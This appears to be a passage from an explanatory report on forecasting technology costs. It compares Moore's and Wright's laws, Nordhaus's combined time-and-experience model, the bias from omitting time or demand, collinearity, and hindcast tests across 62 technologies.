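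Cumulative production smooths out fluctuations in yearly production less for fast-growing products, because the latest year is a larger share of the total. For DRAM, with yearly production growing at a rate of 0.626, that share is 47%. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.139 for the growth of DRAM's cumulative production. The actual figure is 0.133, about half the 0.253 for yearly production.

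Lafond and colleagues found that the formula works fairly well across their data, but the match for a single product can be loose. For beer, it predicts a volatility of 0.024, and the observed value is 0.016. For solar modules, it predicts 0.080, and the observed value is 0.133, possibly because good years came in runs, which a sum smooths less than independent shocks. The formula also assumes small shocks. Zadourian and Klümper calculated the exact volatility for g = 0.1 and found it higher than the formula's value when shocks are moderately large, and lower when they are very large.

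Part of the smoothness in the data comes from an assumption about early production. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much was made before the first recorded year. They assumed that production had always grown at its average recorded rate, which makes the earlier total equal to the first year's output divided by that rate. If a factory made 100 units in the first recorded year and output grew by 10% a year, they would estimate 1,000 earlier units. Cumulative production then grows by exactly 10% in each of the first two years, from 1,000 to 1,100 and then to 1,210. Without the earlier units, it would more than double in the second year, from 100 to 210. The assumption is reasonable, but it builds steady growth into the start of every record. It matters most for slow-growing products such as milk, and very little for solar modules, where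 the estimated earlier total was less than a megawatt.

### The forecast variance of Wright's law

Even if the central forecasts agree, the error bars might differ. To compare them, Lafond and colleagues wrote Wright's law as a random walk too:

ln C(t) = ln C(t−1) − w·x(t) + e(t)

As before, x(t) is the change in log cumulative production in year t. The shocks e(t) are independent, and we write their standard deviation as K_w to distinguish it from the K of Moore's law.

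Let X be the total change in log cumulative production over the next τ years, and assume that the forecaster knows it. The forecast of log cost is ln C(t) − ŵ·X. As with Moore's law, the variances from the estimated slope and from the future shocks add up. The variance of ŵ in such a regression is K_w²/Σx², where the sum covers the n past yearly changes, so

forecast variance = K_w²·(τ + X²/Σx²)

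If cumulative production has always grown at rate g and continues to do so, then X = g·τ and Σx² = n·g². The growth rate cancels out:

forecast variance = K_w²·(τ + τ²/n)

This is the formula for Moore's law from the previous section. K_w and K are also equal under steady growth, because subtracting w·g from each year's change is the same as subtracting a constant m. Wright's law then gives the same central forecast and error bars as Moore's law, but needs more data. The equivalence also holds when the shocks are autocorrelated.

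The formulas differ when past growth varied. With s as the standard deviation of past growth, Σx² is n·(g² + s²). If production then grows in future at its past average rate, the second term becomes

(τ²/n) / (1 + s²/g²)

Variation in past growth therefore makes the forecast more precise if Wright's law is correct. Comparing years of slow and fast growth gives a more accurate estimate of w, which measures how strongly cost responds to production. The variation doesn't reduce the first term, which comes from future shocks.

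For most products the gain is tiny, because summing has already removed most of the variation. For DRAM, s²/g² is 0.044, so the second term shrinks by about 4%, which narrows the error bars for a 20-year forecast from 36 yearly changes by less than 1%. The gain is much larger for wind turbines, whose s²/g² is 0.89. This nearly halves the second term and, with 18 yearly changes, narrows the error bars for a 20-year forecast by about 13%.

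Future production growth also matters because the second term is proportional to X². If production grows twice as fast as in the past, the error in ŵ contributes four times as much. The two laws then also give different central forecasts, so a model that combines time and production becomes useful.

The two forecasts usually differ little, as solar modules show. Lafond and colleagues had 41 years of data and assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past log rate of 0.318 a year. Log cost then falls by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and by 0.1213 under Moore's law. Under both, the price after ten years is about 30% of the starting price. But the Wright forecast depends on cumulative production growing 24-fold in those ten years, and many experts at the time expected solar growth to slow.

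With independent shocks, the 95% range for that ten-year forecast extends a factor of 2.9 either side of the central value under Moore's law and 2.7 under Wright's law. The range is narrower under Wright's law mainly because K_w is slightly smaller than K (0.145 against 0.153). That small advantage assumes that the forecaster knows future production exactly. If cumulative production in ten years is uncertain by a factor of two either way (one standard deviation), the range under Wright's law widens to a factor of about 3.

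## How are time and cumulative production combined in one model?

Researchers combine the two laws in two ways. Some write a single equation in which cost depends on both the date and cumulative production. Others forecast production separately, then use Wright's law to calculate the cost at a future date.

### One equation with both variables

The combined model multiplies a Moore's law term by a Wright's law term:

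C = A·exp(−a·t)·Z^(−b)

Here A is a constant, a is the time coefficient and b is the experience coefficient. In logarithms the terms add up:

ln C = ln A − a·t − b·ln Z

The model reduces to Moore's law when b = 0 and to Wright's law when a = 0. If both are positive, cost falls at the rate a even without new production, and production lowers it further. With a = 0.05 and b = 1/6, cost falls about 4.9% a year with time alone, and each doubling of cumulative production lowers it by another 11%.

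The same model in yearly changes is

ln C(t) − ln C(t−1) = −a − b·x(t) + e(t)

where x(t) is again the change in log cumulative production in year t and e(t) is a random shock. The constant ln A cancels out, and the time trend becomes a fixed −a because t rises by one each year. Lafond and colleagues used this form in their study of American production in the Second World War. The intercept of the regression is the Moore part and the slope is the Wright part.

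The models can be compared on a chart with one point per year, where the horizontal axis shows the growth of log cumulative production and the vertical axis shows the change in log cost. Moore's law is a flat line at −m, because growth makes no difference. Wright's law is a sloping line through the origin, because cost does not change without production. The combined model can be any straight line. If production grew steadily, all the points lie in one cluster and all three lines pass through its centre. The lines differ only where growth is slower or faster than it used to be.

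The centre of the cluster gives an identity that links the coefficients:

m = a + b·g

Dividing by g gives the exponent that a forecaster would find by fitting Wright's law alone:

w = m/g = b + a/g

A forecaster who fits only one of the two laws attributes the whole decline in unit cost to time if it is Moore's law, or to cumulative production if it is Wright's law.

### From shipyards to Nordhaus's equation

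Economists added time trends to experience curves long before anyone tested the combination as a forecasting tool. In 1965 Leonard Rapping studied the Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the war. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, sets out Rapping's equation, which describes output instead of cost. In the notation used here it is

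monthly output = constant · exp(a·t) · Z^b · W^α · L^β

where Z is the yard's own cumulative output, L is hours of labour and W is the number of ways, the berths on which a yard builds its ships. Rapping used W to stand for capital. The signs of a and b are positive because the equation gives the output from a given amount of labour and capital, which rises as unit cost falls.

Rapping pooled data from fifteen shipyards. The experience coefficient averaged 0.23 over six regressions, so a yard that had doubled its cumulative output produced about 17% more with the same shipways and labour. Calendar time had no significant effect, so the combined equation was close to Wright's law in his data.

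Thompson later found that the number of ways was a poor measure of capital because it hardly changed at any one yard while investment continued. At Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest yards, the first fourteen ways and their supporting facilities accounted for only a third of total investment. Much of the rest paid for bigger cranes, welding equipment and buildings for assembling ship sections, and the government approved it after work on the ships had begun. Cumulative output rose along with this investment, so the experience coefficient absorbed its effect. After Thompson allowed for capital, falling quality (hurried welding left some ships prone to fractures) and changes in methods and capacity use, almost nothing remained for learning to explain at Calship. This detailed result is for one yard, but it weakens Rapping's finding as evidence for learning. Rapping had urged "extreme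 caution" in reading his regressions.

Lieberman (1984) ran a similar test for a whole industry in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, using data on 37 chemical products. The study found that learning depended on the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment, not on calendar time. Economies of scale were significant but small. In the standard equation for such data, each product has its own constant, and all products share coefficients for time, cumulative production and yearly production.

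The economist William Nordhaus simplified the equation to only time and cumulative production in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009), which criticised energy and climate models that had adopted learning curves without a time trend. These models choose between technologies by cost, so an exaggerated experience coefficient makes a technology look like a better investment than it is. Rapping and Lieberman had found that time didn't matter once they accounted for experience. Nordhaus asked how leaving time out would affect the estimated learning rate if time did matter.

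In the wartime study, Lafond and colleagues derive a cost equation like Nordhaus's from an output equation like Rapping's. They assume that productivity, meaning output from given inputs, is proportional to Z^b·exp(a·t), that firms produce a required quantity as cheaply as they can, and that wages and the price of capital stay constant. If doubling every input also doubles output, unit cost is inversely proportional to productivity, which gives the combined model exactly.

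If doubling every input more than doubles output, larger yearly production also lowers unit cost. Let s measure these returns to scale, with s = 1 when output merely doubles. Then

ln C = constant − (a/s)·t − (b/s)·ln Z + (1/s − 1)·ln Q

With s = 1.1, doubling yearly production cuts unit cost by about 6%, apart from any learning. The combined model omits this effect, so it assumes that s is 1 or that scale effects are small enough to ignore.

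### What the two coefficients capture

The time coefficient represents the exogenous trend, and the experience coefficient represents everything that comes with making the product, but researchers divide cost declines between the two differently. Nordhaus treats all declines that do not come from the learning curve as exogenous, including those from spillovers from outside the industry, returns to research, economies of scale and fundamental inventions. Lafond and colleagues treat cumulative production as a proxy for all the accumulated effort devoted to a product. Their experience coefficient, b, includes a company's research if it grows with experience, and their time coefficient, a, covers influences such as knowledge from other industries and better economic institutions.

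A regression assigns each influence on cost to the variable that influence moved with, regardless of either definition. Research spending that rose in step with output ends up mostly in b, as the cranes at Calship did, while steady improvement in materials that every industry uses ends up in a. So a positive b does not by itself show that workers learned on the job, and a positive a does not show that the improvement would have happened without the industry's own efforts.

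The model also requires *a* to be constant, so time lowers cost by the same percentage every year. Thompson doubts that this suits the Liberty yards. Calship began building ships while its yard was still under construction, often using very different methods from its later mass production. A smooth exponential cannot represent that change in methods.

The two coefficients still matter for decisions. The coefficient a is the rate at which a buyer gains by waiting. If b reflects a real effect of production on cost, it measures how much a large order would lower the cost.

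### When the growth of production changes

Suppose that log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year while log cumulative production has grown by 0.30 a year. Moore's law gives m = 0.10 and Wright's law gives w = 0.10/0.30 = 1/3. A combined model with a = 0.05 for time and b = 1/6 for production matches the same history, since 0.05 + (1/6)(0.30) = 0.10.

Now let the growth of cumulative production drop to 0.10 a year. Over ten years ln Z rises by 1.0, and the change in log cost under each model is

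Moore's law: −0.10 × 10 = −1.00

Wright's law: −(1/3) × 1.0 = −0.33

Combined model: −0.05 × 10 − (1/6) × 1.0 = −0.67

Exponentiating these numbers gives costs of 37%, 72% and 51% of today's. The next table adds a case with unchanged growth and one where growth speeds up to 0.50 a year.

| Yearly growth of ln Z from now on | Cumulative production after ten years | Moore's law | Combined model | Wright's law |
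|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.7 times today's | 37% | 51% | 72% |
| 0.30 (unchanged) | 20 times today's | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 148 times today's | 37% | 26% | 19% |

If production growth doesn't change, the models forecast the same cost. If it slows, Moore's law gives the lowest forecast, and if it speeds up, Wright's law does.

When a and b are both positive, the combined forecast is between the Moore's law and Wright's law forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, it is a weighted average of the two. The weight on Moore's law is a/m, the share of the past decline that came with time, and the weight on Wright's law is the remaining share, b·g/m. In the example, both weights are one half.

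The forecast therefore depends on how the past decline divides between a and b. Any pair with a + 0.30·b = 0.10 fits the same steady history. The slow-growth forecast is 42% of today's cost with a = 0.08 and b = 0.067, and 63% with a = 0.02 and b = 0.267. The main practical difficulty with the model is that data from a period of steady growth give little help in choosing between these pairs. Nagy and colleagues found that the model fitted past costs well but forecast poorly.

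The slow-growth case also assumes a sudden drop in output. When ln Z grows by 0.30 a year, the latest year's output is about 26% of cumulative production, so yearly output would have to fall by almost 60% for growth to drop to 0.10 at once. If yearly output instead stayed constant, cumulative production would rise 3.6-fold in ten years. Cost would then be 65% of today's under Wright's law and 49% under the combined model.

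### Wright's law with a production forecast

A forecaster can also make Wright's law depend on the date without adding a time trend to the cost equation. The forecaster predicts yearly production, adds it up to get cumulative production at the target date, and puts that total into the law. The resulting cost forecast differs from that of Moore's law only when the production forecast departs from past growth.

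Production is usually assumed to follow an S-shaped diffusion curve, growing exponentially at first and slowing as the market fills up. Under Wright's law, the fall in cost then slows too, as Way, Ives and colleagues explain in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They considered adding variables such as patents or research spending, but decided against it because data are limited and more parameters can make forecasts worse. Instead, they used Wright's law to calculate costs for three scenarios of how fast the world adopts clean energy.

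A government that can influence production can use scenarios to compare the costs that would follow from different choices. A forecast for a particular date also needs a judgement about which path production will take. *Forecasting Costs Electrolysers*, a thesis from the Delft University of Technology, uses an S-curve to project the deployment of electrolysers, the devices that split water to make hydrogen, and a random version of Wright's law to project their cost. It combines the two in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible paths and reports the spread of the resulting costs.

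The price of this method is that errors in the production forecast carry over into the cost forecast. If cumulative production turns out to be F times the forecast, cost will be F^(−w) times what it would have been. The exponent is usually below 1, which dampens the error. With w = 1/3, an error of a factor of two in production changes the cost by a factor of 1.26. The combined model needs a production forecast too, but with b = 1/6 the same error changes cost by a factor of only 1.12. If the production error is independent of the other errors, it adds

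w² × (variance of the forecast of ln Z)

to the forecast variance of Wright's law, or the same with b² in the combined model.

Uncertainty about future production can make a large difference to the forecast cost of solar panels. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) found that their S-curve forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. They expect solar panels to supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050 (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), with a 90% range from 18 to 290, a 16-fold difference. If cumulative production of panels varies by about as much, then with the w of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues fitted for solar modules, the cost at the low end of production is 2.9 times the cost at the high end.

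Over 25 years, ordinary shocks to cost matter more than uncertainty about production. With a K_w of 0.145 for solar modules and independent shocks, the 90% range for cost at the end of that period spans a factor of about 11 even if production is known exactly. Uncertainty about production widens the range to a factor of about 14, which is a fairly small increase, provided that the production range is right.

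That range is itself uncertain. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), gives 13 to 470 petawatt-hours for the same year. He also found that standard ways of fitting S-curves tend to put the final level too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is already visible. Forecasts that use such a curve in Wright's law will therefore tend to underestimate production and overestimate cost.

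Errors in forecasts of production and cost may not be independent. If a technology's cost falls faster than expected, people buy more of it, and under Wright's law the extra production lowers its cost further. A fixed production forecast leaves out this feedback. Some energy models include it by making cost and deployment depend on each other, but Way and colleagues point out that modellers then have to limit how fast deployment can grow, or the model projects implausibly fast adoption. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) describes a plan to build the same feedback into a simulation of the British economy, with S-curve adoption and costs that fall as deployment expands.

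## Why is it hard to separate learning from the passage of time?

Since w = b + a/g under steady growth, fitting Wright's law alone overstates the effect of production by a/g when a and g are both positive. Nordhaus based his critique of learning curves on this result, in the 2009 working paper and in *The Energy Journal* in 2014.

If time also lowers cost, fitting Wright's law alone overstates the learning exponent, and the error is largest for products whose production grows slowly. Suppose that time alone lowers cost by 1% a year. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, the time effect adds 0.03 to the exponent. If it grows by 3% a year, the time effect adds 0.33, and a product with no learning appears to have a learning rate of about 21%.

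### Cheaper goods sell more

Production may also grow because cost falls. *How useful are learning curves, really*, an article in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives an example. Suppose that basic science or ideas from other industries cut the cost of solar panels by 20% every two years, regardless of how many panels are made, and that sales double whenever the price falls by 20%. The industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels so far, 0.2 of them in the last two years. It makes 0.4 megawatts in the next two years and 0.8 in the two after that. Cumulative production therefore doubles every two years, and cost falls by 20% with each doubling.

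That is the learning rate people often quote for real solar panels, but here a government that ordered more panels would not lower their cost. The exponent, 0.32, is the inverse of the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), which is about 3.1. The learning curve in the example therefore measures how buyers respond to price.

### Adding demand to the model

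Nordhaus combined both directions of cause. He assumed that price is proportional to cost, so both fall at the rate m, and that production grows steadily, so yearly and cumulative production both grow at the rate g. Sales grow because the price falls and because population and income rise:

g = ε·m + z

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand and z is the autonomous growth rate, the growth that would occur at a constant price. Costs follow the combined model, m = a + b·g. Solving the two equations together gives

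m = (a + b·z) / (1 − ε·b)

g = (ε·a + z) / (1 − ε·b)

and dividing m by g gives the exponent that a researcher would find by fitting Wright's law alone:

w = (a + b·z) / (ε·a + z)

To recover b from this, the researcher would also need good estimates of a, ε and z.

Nordhaus worked through two cases for a typical industry with ε = 1, z = 0.04 and a = 0.01. The table adds the growth rates and learning rates that follow from his numbers.

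| | No learning | Some learning |
|---|---|---|
| True exponent, b | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yearly fall in log cost, m | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Yearly growth of cumulative production, g | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| Fitted exponent, w | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| True learning rate | 0% | 16% |
| Apparent learning rate | 13% | 24% |

### When the bias is upward

Subtracting b from w gives the size of the bias:

w − b = a·(1 − ε·b) / (ε·a + z)

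If a and z are positive, the bias is upward when ε·b is below 1. Nordhaus's working paper reverses this inequality, giving ε·b above 1 as the condition for an upward bias, and the 2010 version in a National Academies workshop summary contains the same error. His conclusion still holds because he expected elasticities below 4, which put ε·b below 1 when b = 0.25. His two worked cases also meet the correct condition.

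If ε·b were above 1, a 1% fall in cost would raise sales enough to lower cost by more than another 1%. Growth would then speed up without limit, and the equations would have no solution with steadily growing production. So wherever the model describes a steadily growing market, a positive a makes w too high.

If a is negative, w comes out too low. This can happen because costs sometimes rise with time for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, as when pollution controls raised the cost of coal plants. The claim that learning curves overstate learning therefore depends on a being positive. One reason to expect a positive a is that some progress happens before a product is on sale. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found significant technical progress before commercial production.

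### Nordhaus's regressions

Nordhaus used two sets of American data to test how stable the estimates are. One was the productivity of the non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used. He estimated cumulative output since 1800 by assuming that output grew 3.9% a year before 1929. The learning coefficient was 0.278 with cumulative output as the only variable, and 2.149 when he added a time trend.

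A coefficient of 2.149 would mean that each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 77%. Productivity rose by only about 1% a year while cumulative output grew by nearly 4%, so the time coefficient must have been about −0.07 to match the history. Costs would then have risen by about 7% a year without learning, which is implausible. The estimate is therefore unstable, but this is not evidence that leaving out time biases the coefficient upward, because adding the trend should then have lowered it.

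The other set covered 34 industries, from farming and rail transport to computers, over periods of up to 60 years. Nordhaus measured the fall in cost by comparing average hourly earnings with the price of the industry's product. Without a time trend, only 4 of the 34 learning coefficients were between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The median was 1.16, a fall in cost of about 55% per doubling, and the highest was 10.1, which would cut cost about a thousandfold per doubling. The a/g term would produce high values in large industries that grow slowly.

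Nordhaus then added a time trend for each industry. The correlation between the learning coefficients estimated with and without the trend was 0.009, so an industry's coefficient in one version gave practically no information about its coefficient in the other.

People seldom fit Wright's law to sectors as broad as retail trade. Nordhaus defended using such sectors because the government's price and output indexes for them are unusually good. He also showed that the learning curves of separate processes combine into one industry curve with an average exponent, provided that growth is steady, a process's growth rate has little correlation with its learning rate, and measurement is accurate. Even so, the regressions are stronger evidence that estimates are fragile than they are of the size of the bias for a single product such as a solar panel.

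### Collinearity

Time and the logarithm of cumulative production usually rise together in nearly straight lines, so the data provide little information for separating their effects. This problem, called collinearity, is distinct from the bias caused by leaving one of the variables out. A regression that includes both can give estimates that are right on average over many data sets but far off in any one of them.

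A formula for the standard error of b shows how serious the problem is. If the combined model is fitted to n yearly changes with independent shocks, then approximately

standard error of b = σ / (s·√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks to log cost and s is the standard deviation of the yearly growth of log cumulative production. Only variation in growth helps. If growth were perfectly steady, s would be zero and no amount of data would give an estimate of b. When Wright's law is fitted alone, √(g² + s²) takes the place of s. The average growth rate then counts as information about learning, which makes the estimate look much more precise.

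DRAM has 36 yearly changes, with a shock size of about 0.383, an average growth rate of 0.634 and an s of 0.133. The standard error is about 0.10 for Wright's law alone and about 0.48 for the combined model. Since the fitted w is 0.68, the combined model's standard error is too large to rule out either that b is zero or that Wright's law explains everything. Separating these two possibilities by two standard errors would take about 72 yearly changes, twice the number available.

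The errors in the two coefficients also offset each other, because the fitted line must pass close to the average of the data. If the estimate of b for DRAM is too high by 0.48, the estimate of a will be too low by about 0.30 a year. A regression can therefore produce a very large learning coefficient together with a time trend of rising costs, as in Nordhaus's productivity data.

### Estimates for energy technologies and factories

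Papineau (2006), in *An economic perspective on experience curves and dynamic economies in renewable energy*, added a time trend to experience curves for solar panels, solar thermal power and wind. Cumulative experience was in general highly significant on its own and highly insignificant once time was added. Collinearity between experience and time can produce this pattern even when learning is real, because it widens the standard errors. Lafond and colleagues report that the experience coefficient also fell a great deal, but with such wide errors a low estimate does not establish that learning was absent.

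Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007), in *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves*, found that learning rates for wind power in four western European countries differed significantly with the model and the statistical method. Lafond and colleagues report that adding a time trend had dramatic effects in some versions of the model. In versions that included research spending, the trend tended to absorb the effect of research and left the experience coefficient fairly stable. So the meaning of the time trend depends on which other variables are in the equation.

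Investment in newer machines may also be mistaken for an effect of time. Using data on individual plants, Bahk and Gort found in 1993 that the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed once they accounted for the age of the equipment.

Jamasb (2007) found that simple learning curves overstate learning, particularly for newer energy technologies. The a/g formula alone implies the opposite, because production of new technologies usually grows fast. The result suggests that the part of the cost decline unrelated to production is large for these technologies, perhaps because research contributes most early on.

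### False learning from lasting shocks

Cost shocks that last for several years can produce what looks like a learning curve even without learning. In a simulation by Thompson, as Lafond and colleagues describe it, cost depended only on time and autocorrelated shocks, and demand was elastic. Experience-curve regressions still found an effect of experience.

Learning is hard to separate from the passage of time because lasting shocks make low costs and high output coincide. Suppose a new source of cheap raw material keeps a product's cost 20% below its trend for five years. The lower price raises sales, so cumulative production climbs above its own trend while cost is still low. A regression would then associate high cumulative production with low cost, even if it included a time trend. Including time removes the bias from a steady trend but not the bias from buyers responding to shocks.

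Thompson's other work also gives reasons to doubt that production alone explains long declines in cost. Thompson (2010) concluded in *Learning by Doing*, a review of the field, that when productivity keeps growing for a long time, factors other than passive learning are generally involved. Passive learning is the improvement that comes from repeating the work, without deliberate research or investment.

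### The effect on technology choice

Energy and climate models often choose between technologies by the discounted cost of all present and future production. If there is learning, a unit made today has a benefit beyond its own use, because it raises cumulative production at every later date and so lowers the cost of everything made afterwards. Let r be the discount rate. In steady growth, the saving v years from now is b·g·C·exp(−m·v), and adding up the discounted savings over all future years gives

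total marginal cost = C·(1 − b·g/(r + m))

Nordhaus called the term b·g/(r + m) the learning discount. In his example, production grows by 10% a year, the discount rate is 5% and the learning coefficient is 0.3. There is no time trend, so m is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the learning discount is 0.03/0.08, or about 37%. The true cost to society of another unit is therefore about 63% of its current cost.

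Later buyers receive this benefit but do not pay today's producers for it, so a subsidy of 37% would be efficient if the coefficient were right. If instead b is 0.1 and a time trend of 0.02 accounts for the rest of the same decline in cost, the learning discount and the efficient subsidy are both 0.01/0.08, or 12.5%.

An error of this size can change which technology a model selects. Suppose technology A costs $100 a unit and technology B, which has no learning, costs $80. With b = 0.3, the total marginal cost of A is $62.50, so the model selects A. With b = 0.1 and the same cost history, the total marginal cost of A is $87.50, so the model selects B.

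Nordhaus gave a similar example with a discount rate of 3%, where estimating b as 0.3 when its true value is 0.1 doubles the learning discount from 25% to 50%. This calculation assumes no time trend in either case, so cost falls more slowly when b is lower. If a time trend makes up the difference, the true discount is only 17%, and the estimated 50% is about three times the true value.

Nordhaus's 2009 paper gave larger figures, calculated numerically over 200 years. If all progress really comes with time, a model with a learning coefficient of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% understates marginal cost by 39–51% in that calculation. The later formula gives 29% when production grows 10% a year and 11% when it grows 3%. Nordhaus warned that models could easily underestimate costs by a factor of two. Under the formula, an error that large requires a combination such as a coefficient of 0.3, growth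 of 10% and a discount rate of 3%.

### Ways to get a better estimate

Fitting yearly changes instead of levels makes the standard errors more realistic. In the simplest learning regression on Nordhaus's productivity data, the correlation between one year's residual and the next was 0.89. A year above the fitted curve was therefore very likely to be followed by another, so a regression that treats the years as independent gives error margins that are much too narrow. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, taking yearly changes removes most of this problem.

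Using yearly changes does not make growth more variable, however, so the estimate of b is still imprecise when production grew steadily. Reverse causation also remains, because a shock that lowers this year's cost can raise this year's sales. Lafond and colleagues show that the regression separates a from b directly if demand does not respond to price (ε = 0). Wartime orders nearly met this condition and also made production rise and fall sharply.

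Another approach uses an instrument, a variable that affects production but is related to cost only through production. A researcher predicts production from the instrument and then relates cost to the predicted part, which leaves out any sales that came from lower costs. Söderholm and Sundqvist used this method. A good instrument addresses reverse causation but does little about collinearity, because the predicted part of production varies less than production itself. If the instrument grows steadily, like population, the prediction is almost a time trend.

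More detailed data can also help. Levitt, List and Syverson studied defects during a car plant's first year after a major redesign. Lafond and colleagues note that the time trend and experience had opposite signs in the weekly data, a problem that did not appear in the larger set of daily data.

The car plant also provides good evidence of learning that does not depend on separating two trends. What's New Under the Sun recounts how workers and auditors traced a poor fit between two parts to variation in a moulded component, which the plant fixed by changing the chemical mix of the plastic. When a second shift started during the year, its defect rate on its first full day matched the first shift's, so the knowledge was in the plant's procedures and not only in the workers' heads. The plant introduced no major new production technology in that period. But this evidence covers one year at one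 plant and measures defects instead of cost, so it does not show how much learning contributed to decades of falling costs.

### When Wright's law is still usable

The bias in w is harmless when forecasting under steady production growth, because all the models give the same cost. It matters when production growth will change, or when someone wants to change it.

Even then, cumulative production can sometimes stand in for the real causes of falling cost. Lafond and colleagues cite Witajewski-Baltvilks and co-authors (2015), who derived explicit conditions under which it can do so and still give coefficients suitable for climate-policy models. In general, a proxy works as long as its past relationship with the causes continues. For example, if companies have always spent a fixed share of sales on research, and would do the same with sales from a subsidy, then w includes a real effect of the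 subsidy through research. It does not include such an effect if the progress came from university laboratories that do not respond to sales.

Nordhaus's second case, where b is 0.25 and w is 0.4, shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a policy doubles the autonomous growth of demand from 0.04 to 0.08 a year. Once growth has settled, cumulative production grows at 0.12 a year instead of 0.067, and log cost falls by 0.040 a year instead of 0.027. After ten years at this rate, cost is 67% of its starting level. Without the policy it would have been 77%, and Moore's law predicts 77% in either case, so it misses the policy's benefit. Wright's law, given the correct production forecast, predicts 62%, which overstates the benefit by about half.

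## Which law forecast best when tested on dozens of technologies?

Wright's law forecast best in the largest comparison described so far in this report, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts for 62 technologies in the same study that confirmed Sahal's identity. They started with six equations, dropped one, and found only small differences among the other five. Hindcasts can rank the laws without showing how much of a cost decline comes from learning.

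### The six equations

Three of the equations are Moore's law, Wright's law and the combined model, called "Nordhaus". The other three use production data in different ways. Cumulative production Z includes the current year's output Q, so Z − Q is the total at the end of the previous year.

| Name | Equation | What the forecaster must know about the target year |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | C = C0·exp(−m·t) | The date |
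| Wright | C = B·Z^(−w) | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | C = B·(Z − Q)^(−w) | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | C = B·Q^(−d) | Yearly production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | C = B·Q^(−d)·(Z − Q)^(−f) | Yearly production, and cumulative production a year earlier |
| Nordhaus (combined model) | C = A·exp(−a·t)·Z^(−b) | The date and cumulative production |

Goddard's equation comes from *Debunking the Learning Curve*, a 1982 article in which C. Goddard argued that unit cost falls purely because of economies of scale. A factory that makes more each year spreads its fixed costs over more units, and its past output makes no difference. If yearly production falls, unit cost rises again, by 26% if d is a third and production halves. Under Wright's law it would keep falling slowly, because even a poor year adds to cumulative production.

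*What's Experience Got to Do with It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000) examines the sources of cost reduction at a large maker of speciality chemicals. As Lafond and colleagues summarise the argument, experience lowers cost indirectly. A company that has sold a lot of a product expects to sell a lot more, so it has a stronger reason to pay for research that makes the product cheaper. The Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen equation combines Wright's law with Goddard's and leaves out research spending, so the hindcasts test only whether cumulative and annual production forecast cost better together than separately.

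### How the test worked

The 62 technologies included chemicals, hardware and energy technologies. Nagy and colleagues used every data set they could find that had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. The records cover 10 to 39 years, and the longest are for primary aluminium, primary magnesium, DRAM and transistors.

For each year in each record, they fitted every equation by least squares to the earlier data and forecast the cost in all later years. The error of a forecast is

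log C − log Ĉ

where Ĉ is the forecast and the logarithms are to base 10. An error of 0.3 in either direction is therefore a factor of two. The five equations that they ranked produced 37,745 errors, or 7,549 each.

Forecasts started from the fitted line, even when the latest price was well above or below it. Nagy and colleagues chose this because it matched how people had always presented these laws and gave more stable errors than starting from the latest price.

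A 39-year record contains up to 741 pairs of a starting year and a later target year, compared with at most 45 in a ten-year record. Only the longest records provide forecasts 25 years ahead.

A plain average of the errors would not be a fair basis for ranking. Errors grow with the horizon, and neighbouring hindcasts tend to miss in the same direction. A forecast for 1990 made in 1980 uses nearly the same data as one made in 1981, and both aim at the same price. Nagy and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of the errors. They searched for a transformation that made the errors grow in a straight line with the horizon τ, and settled on the square root:

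expected √|error| = intercept + slope × τ

Each law has its own intercept and slope, and each technology shifts both up or down, because some cost histories are harder to forecast than others under any law. Nagy and colleagues treated these shifts as random draws from one common distribution, so the model had 16 parameters instead of the 620 needed for a separate line for every law and technology. They also let errors be more similar when their starting and target years were closer, so the model did not treat thousands of overlapping forecasts as independent.

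### The size of a typical error

The five laws had intercepts between 0.16 and 0.19 and slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025, the root error ten years ahead is 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.42. Its square is 0.176, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of 10^0.176, or 1.5. If a product turns out to cost $100, a typical forecast made ten years earlier would have been about $67 or $150.

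The next table gives typical errors as factors. The second and third rows keep the intercept at 0.17 and change only the slope. The second row uses the range of slopes that Nagy and colleagues found for the laws, and the third uses the range they found for the technologies.

| | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Lowest to highest slope among the five laws | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
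| Lowest to highest slope among the 62 technologies | 1.1 to 2.1 | 1.2 to 8.7 |

Forecast error depends much more on the technology than on the law. The slopes range about eight times as widely across technologies as across laws, and the intercepts about nine times as widely. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, and their costs change slowly. Sodium's cost fell by 1.3% a year and aluminium's by 1.5% in the data that Lafond and colleagues later used, so even a forecast of no change would have been off by only about 15% after ten years. Nagy and colleagues did not compare the laws with a no-change forecast, so their results don't show how much any law improves on one for products whose costs change slowly.

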